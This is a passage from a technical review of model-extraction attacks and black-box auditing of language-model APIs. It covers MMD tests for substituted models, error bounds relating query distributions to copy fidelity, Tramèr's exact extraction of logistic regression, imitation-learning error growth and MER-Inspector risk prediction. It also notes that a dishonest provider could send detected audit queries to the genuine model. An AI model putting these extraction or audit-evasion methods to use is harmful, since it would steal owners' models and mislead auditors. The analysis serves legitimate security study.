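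Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was 0.03 from Meta's version on the Wikipedia task, about as far as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Perplexity's completions were less varied than the reference model's, so the discrepancy could be due to a change in how it sampled words rather than a different model.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the test to unofficial resellers of commercial models. One reseller's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" both differed from the official versions on mathematics and science questions. A newer method, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoids query patterns that would reveal an audit, because a dishonest company that detected the audit could send those queries to the genuine model.

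### Different text, same ability

None of these tests can show whether one model is a copy of another. The MMD test is so sensitive that almost any imitation would fail it. When Gao and colleagues finetuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples, the test had more than 50% power after a single pass, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. The finetuned model was derived from the original, but its text no longer had the same distribution.

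A small distance doesn't prove copying either. Gao and colleagues found that models from the same family usually wrote similar text, which they attribute to shared training data. Models that two companies trained separately on much the same data might also write similar text.

The distance also does not reliably measure ability. Gao and colleagues compared the MMD between pairs of endpoints with the difference in their accuracy on programming problems, and found only a moderate relationship (R² = 0.39). Some pairs were far apart even though both endpoints solved under 10% of the problems. In one such pair, one model wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense.

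Models can also write nearly identical text but differ greatly in ability. Suppose two models always write the same 50-token solution except for the last token, which gives the right answer in one and a wrong answer in the other. Their accuracies are 100% and 0%, but the squared MMD is only 0.04 on a scale that runs to 2. The test would easily detect the difference because both models are perfectly consistent, but the distance would not show how much the difference matters.

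An owner who wants evidence of copying can watermark the model's output. *Watermark Basins* (2026) looks for traces of a watermark in models distilled from marked text. In its experiments, students trained on marked reasoning did as well on two mathematics tests as a student trained on unmarked reasoning. An owner can therefore mark output without making it less useful to legitimate users who distil it.

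## What a small distance guarantees

In the cases so far, queries close to the victim's normal inputs sometimes produced a good copy and sometimes a poor one. A few short proofs explain why and show how small a distance must be before it guarantees anything. The distances in the robot experiments are far too large for that.

### From queries to normal inputs

Let P be the distribution of inputs the victim normally receives and Q the distribution of the attacker's queries. Let ℓ(x) be the copy's error on input x, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a classifier, ℓ(x) could be 1 when copy and victim give different labels and 0 when they agree, which makes its average one minus the fidelity. An attacker can estimate the average error under Q by holding back some of the victim's answers, but what matters is the average under P. The gap between the two is

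$$E_P[\ell]-E_Q[\ell]=\int \ell(x)\,\big(p(x)-q(x)\big)\,dx\ \le\int_{p>q}\big(p(x)-q(x)\big)\,dx=TV(P,Q)$$

The inequality assumes the worst case, in which the copy is completely wrong wherever p exceeds q and completely right everywhere else. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, says that total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. Together they give

$$E_P[\ell]\ \le\ E_Q[\ell]+TV(P,Q)\ \le\ E_Q[\ell]+\sqrt{\tfrac12\,KL(P\|Q)}$$

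If a copy disagrees with the victim on 2% of queries, and the total variation distance between the distributions of queries and normal inputs is 0.1, the copy disagrees with the victim on at most 12% of normal inputs.

For the Hopper robot, Zhuang and colleagues report a final divergence of 0.51. If this is the total divergence, the copy's average error could be about 0.505 higher on the reference states than on the queries, which is already a weak guarantee. If 0.51 is instead an average per reading, the total is 5.6 and the bound is 1.67. No error can exceed 1, so that bound guarantees nothing. The copy still earned about 97% of the victim's return.

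Pinsker's inequality accounts for only part of the looseness. If the whole divergence came from misplaced means, each about one standard deviation off, the exact total variation would be 0.91, which is nearly as useless as the Pinsker term. Reducing that term to 0.05 would require a total divergence of 0.005, with every mean correct to within 0.03 standard deviations. Most of the looseness comes from the worst-case assumption. Hopper's copy evidently didn't fail completely in the states the attacker undersampled, because a network that has learned the victim's rule in one region often extends it to the next.

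### Covering the inputs

A different bound depends on whether the queries cover the victim's inputs at all. Suppose no input is more than C times as likely under P as under Q. Then

$$E_P[\ell]=\int \ell(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx\ \le\ C\,E_Q[\ell]$$

This *density-ratio bound* multiplies the error on queries, whereas the previous bound adds a total variation term to it. The attacker can therefore lower the density-ratio bound by training a better copy, and a copy with no error on the query distribution has none on normal inputs. The total variation term stays the same however well the copy performs on the queries.

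The table shows both bounds applied to a single reading with reference distribution N(0,1), for a copy whose average error on queries is 1%.

| Query distribution | KL, reference to queries | Total variation | C | Error bound from total variation | Error bound from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, s.d. 3 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 3 | 49% | 3% |
| Mean 0, s.d. 1/3 | 2.90 | 0.48 | infinite | 49% | none |
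| Mean 1, s.d. 1 | 0.50 | 0.38 | infinite | 39% | none |
| Mean 1, s.d. 2 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 2.4 | 39% | 2.4% |

Queries spread three times too widely and queries spread three times too narrowly are at the same total variation distance from the reference distribution, but only the wide ones cover it. If an attacker's mean is off by one standard deviation, doubling the spread slightly increases the total variation but reduces C from infinity to 2.4. Covering the victim's inputs can therefore matter more than matching how often each one occurs.

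However, wide coverage loosens the bound, because the ratios multiply across independent readings. If the queries are three times too wide in all 11 of Hopper's readings, C is 3¹¹, or 177,147, and the bound is informative only if the copy's error on queries is below one in 177,147. An infinite C can exaggerate the problem, because it may come from extremely rare inputs. An evaluator can leave those inputs out and add their small probability to the bound.

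### An exact copy from unlike queries

Good copies don't always need even this coverage. CIFAR-100 photographs show none of CIFAR-10's classes, and they still produced a good copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier. The clearest example is *logistic regression*, a simple classifier for two classes. It multiplies each of d input numbers by a weight, adds the results and a constant β, and turns the total into a probability:

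$$f(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+\beta)}}\qquad\text{so}\qquad \ln\frac{f(x)}{1-f(x)}=w\cdot x+\beta$$

The attacker knows x and f(x), so every query gives a linear equation in the d weights and the constant. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that d + 1 queries are enough to solve for all of them, as long as no equation follows from the others. When d = 2, for instance, the three queries must not lie on a straight line.

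Suppose a logistic regression model with one input returns 26.9% for x = 0 and 73.1% for x = 1. The log-odds are −1 and 1, so the attacker can calculate that the intercept β is −1 and the weight is 2. The resulting copy is exact everywhere, even if the victim's normal inputs all lie around 5, where the attacker sent no queries. In that case, the total variation distance between the queries and the normal inputs is 1 and the KL divergence is infinite.

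Tramèr and colleagues tried this on six datasets. The copies gave the same labels as the victim models on all test data and on all random points from across the input space, and their probabilities differed by less than one billionth. The attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than 10 cents at Google's prices.

The attack works because the attacker knows the form of the model and receives precise probabilities. If the attacker in the example had queried x = 50, the probability would have been so close to 1 that a computer would round it to 1, making the equation useless. Queries near the victim's decision boundary are therefore better here than realistic queries far from it.

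Copying a more flexible model takes more queries. For a small neural network with 2,225 parameters, 1,112 queries produced a copy that agreed with the victim on 98.2% of test inputs but only 94.3% of random points. With 11,125 queries, both figures were above 99.9%. When the victims returned only labels, some attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries.

In another of the paper's experiments, copying the model also exposed its training data. A *kernel* logistic regression includes some of its training examples among its parameters, so an attacker who solves for the parameters recovers those examples too. Tramèr's team assumed the attacker wouldn't know the training distribution, so they started from random images. The solution revealed recognisable handwritten digits from the training set, without the attacker first estimating the distribution.

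### A perfect match and a poor copy

Matching the distribution exactly doesn't guarantee a good copy. Suppose the victim model takes the positions of two switches as input and answers "yes" when exactly one is on. All four combinations are equally common, and the attacker queries them equally often, so the distance between the two distributions is zero by any measure. But if the copy is a linear classifier, which separates the classes with one straight line, it can match the victim on at most three of the four combinations, so its fidelity cannot exceed 75%, however many queries the attacker sends.

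The bounds still hold, because the copy's error is also at least 25% on the queries. A small distance limits how much the error can change between queries and normal inputs, but it doesn't make the error on queries small. The error on queries depends on the copy's design, its starting weights and the number of examples.

### When mistakes change the next input

A copied classifier's mistake doesn't affect the next image it receives, but a copied robot policy's mistake changes the robot's next state, where the copy may make more mistakes. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that these *compounding errors* can make the copy's losses grow with the square of the task's length.

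Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) restate the theorem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose a run has T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and the copy would choose a different action from the victim in a share ε of the states the victim visits. Then

$$\text{cost of the copy}\ \le\ \text{cost of the victim}+T^2\varepsilon$$

Over one of the victim's runs, the copy would make Tε mistakes on average. In the worst case, one mistake leaves the robot on the ground for the rest of the run and loses up to T in reward, so the total loss could reach T²ε. In a run of 1,000 steps, a copy that agrees with the victim 99.9% of the time could lose all its reward, since T²ε is 1,000.

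Some tasks show this quadratic growth, but in many the extra cost grows more slowly. If the victim could recover from any single mistake at a cost of at most u, the extra cost is at most uTε, where ε is now the copy's error in the states that *the copy* visits. Ross and colleagues propose reducing that error with an algorithm called DAgger, which runs the copy, asks the expert what it would have done in each state, adds the answers to the training data and repeats. DAgger suits model theft well because the victim answers queries about any state, but the attacker needs access to the environment, which Zhuang's attacker doesn't have.

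### Counting whole runs

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the quadratic loss is often avoidable, even for a copy trained only on recorded runs. They consider ρ, the probability that the copy and the victim would choose different actions at least once during a run. If they never differ, they collect the same reward. If the total reward always lies between 0 and R, then

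$$\text{loss of return}\ \le\ R\rho\ \le\ R\,T\varepsilon$$

With rewards of up to 1 per step, R equals T and the right-hand side is the old T²ε. But ρ can be much smaller than Tε. For example, if 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps each contain 1,000 disagreements in total, ρ is 1 when every run has one disagreement and 0.001 when they all occur in the same run. The copy agrees with the victim on 99.9% of steps in both cases, so the share of runs without any disagreement is more useful to report than per-step agreement.

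Foster and colleagues show that a standard way of training classifiers, minimising the logarithmic loss, keeps ρ under control. For a victim that always chooses the same action in a given state,

$$\text{loss of return}\ \le\ 4R\,D_H^2,\qquad D_H^2\le\frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here n is the number of recorded runs, |Π| is the number of candidate controllers for the copy, and the second inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The squared Hellinger distance D_H² = ∫(√p − √q)² compares the victim's and the copy's distributions over *whole runs*. If the number of candidate controllers stays the same, longer runs don't require more recordings to keep the same fraction of the reward. Foster and colleagues found that longer runs did not increase the copy's relative loss in experiments with Walker2D and an Atari game.

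The second inequality requires one of the possible controllers to match the victim exactly. Real attackers may not meet this condition, for example when a small model imitates a large one. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that the usual training can then pick a copy whose squared Hellinger distance from the victim is larger than that of a good available copy by a factor proportional to the sequence length. The result also covers language models. Another method of choosing the copy avoids this growth in theory, but it requires far too much computation to be practical.

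### Why a less faithful distribution can help

Motor commands cause a further problem because they can take any value in a range, so a copy almost never matches them exactly. Suppose a robot's distance x from a line becomes x′ = 1.1x + u at each step, where u is the motor command. The victim uses u = −0.6x, which halves the distance at each step. The robot starts on the line, so every recorded state is x = 0 and every recorded command is 0.

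An attacker who queries only x = 0 matches the state distribution exactly but learns nothing about how the victim corrects a deviation. If the copy always answers 0.001, its error on the victim's states is tiny, but the robot's deviation from the line grows by 10% plus 0.001 at each step and reaches about 138 units after 100 steps.

This robot would drift away without correction, but *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a copy's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task even when disturbances die out on their own. This can happen to a smooth, deterministic copy trained on the runs of a smooth, predictable victim. The paper also shows that ordinary imitation avoids this growth if the recorded states are spread out enough. Exponential growth is the worst case, and Foster's Walker2D copies, which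 also produced continuous commands, didn't have this problem.

One remedy is to make the training data less like the victim's normal behaviour. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, add random noise to the expert's actions while recording some of its runs, so the recordings include small deviations and the expert's corrections. They prove that this prevents errors from growing exponentially if the expert can recover from small disturbances, and the method considerably improved imitation of a simulated HalfCheetah. In the example above, a few queries slightly to either side of the line would reveal the −0.6. These queries would also increase the distance from the victim's state distribution, so an evaluator who looked only at that distance would prefer the less informative data collected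 without them.

### Comparing what the two controllers do

A different comparison does limit the loss of return. Let d_v(s, a) be the share of steps in which the victim is in state s and takes action a, and let d_c(s, a) be the same for the copy when it runs in the environment. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, a controller's return is T times its average reward under these frequencies. The argument that gave the first bound then gives

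$$|\text{return of victim}-\text{return of copy}|\ \le\ T\cdot TV(d_v,d_c)$$

If the total variation is 0.03, the returns in a run of 1,000 steps differ by at most 30. The bound has no T² factor because d_c already includes the consequences of the copy's mistakes. For example, a copy that falls over spends much of its time on the ground, which increases the distance.

The KL scores for robots compare the victim's states with the queries, so they don't measure the copy. The evaluators ran the copies to measure their returns, and they could have logged the states and actions from the same runs.

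*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses these frequencies to study copies that cannot fully reproduce the expert. It gives a method whose loss of return is at most a constant times the smallest distance between the expert's frequencies and those of any available controller, plus an error from limited data. The constant grows with the effective length of the task. The method requires knowing the frequencies every controller would produce, so it mainly shows what is possible in principle.

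They also explain why the expert's states may be the wrong ones to learn from. A humanoid robot might be able to finish a backflip from the halfway point but unable to get there, so examples from the second half of the flip would be of little use. They recommend practising from a wider set of states, including those the copy can reach, and their experiments support this.

Total variation is too strict for continuous commands. If the copy's commands always differ from the victim's by 0.001, the two sets of frequencies may not overlap, in which case the total variation is 1. Optimal transport distance, W, handles this better because it is small when the commands and states are nearly the same. If the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between state-action pairs, the returns differ by at most T·L·W(d_v, d_c). A small difference in return does not imply a small distance under either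 measure, because controllers with the same return can act differently.

### Predicting the risk from the victim

All these bounds need information about the attacker's queries or the finished copy, and a company deciding whether to release a model has neither. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MER-Inspector*, try to predict which of two classifiers an attacker could copy more faithfully by looking only at the victims. They use two measures. One is the victim's accuracy. The other, *model recovery complexity* (MRC), is

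$$MRC=\Delta_f^{\top}\,\Theta^{-1}\,\Delta_f$$

Here Δ_f is how much the victim's outputs on its training examples changed during training. Each entry of the matrix Θ measures how similarly two examples would change the network's weights.

In the paper's derivation, MRC is the squared length of the part of the victim's weight change that the copy can recover. The paper nevertheless describes MRC as a distance between the victim's and the copy's weight changes, with a small value meaning a higher risk. This doesn't fit the derivation, because for a given total change, a larger value would leave less that the copy can't recover. MRC makes more sense as a measure of how complicated the victim's learned behaviour is.

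The researchers trained victim models of 16 network designs, drawn from four families, on each of five image datasets. The attacker queried each victim with the victim's own training images and trained a copy of the same design. The researchers took the copy's fidelity on test images as the victim's true risk. They then trained a small network to pick the riskier victim in each pair. The table shows how often it was right on held-out pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

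| Pairs of victims | Accuracy only | MRC only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 53.7% | 88.9% | 79.6% |
| Different families | 89.8% | 55.4% | 93.0% |
| All pairs | 85.0% | 70.4% | 89.6% |

MRC is useful within a family, where accuracies are similar. Three ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 had accuracies of 90.9%, 91.7% and 92.4%, but the fidelity of their copies fell from 81.4% to 80.9% to 80.3%. MRC rose across the three, as it should if it measures how hard a model is to copy. Adding accuracy to MRC made the predictions within families worse, but only by five of the 54 test pairs.

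The test may also have been too easy. The dataset contains every pair twice, once in each order. If the split was random, most test pairs also appeared in the training data in reverse order, and the network could have memorized the answers. A fairer test would leave whole network designs out of the training data.

MRC added little when the attack changed. The researchers reused the trained comparison network on attackers who queried CIFAR-10 victims with CIFAR-100 images, saw only labels, or chose 20,000 queries by one of two strategies. Accuracy alone gave the right answer for 88% to 92% of all pairs, and MRC alone for 52% to 55%. Using both gave the right answer at most about two percentage points more often than accuracy alone.

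MRC is at least quick to compute. For a network with nearly 40 million parameters, it took 269 seconds with 100 sample images, while even a simple attack took 2,980 seconds. But measuring accuracy is faster still, and accuracy may predict risk for reasons that have little to do with theft. Two accurate models agree on most inputs even if neither was copied from the other. Comparing each copy's fidelity with that of a model trained independently on the true labels would show how much of the predicted risk comes from querying the victim.
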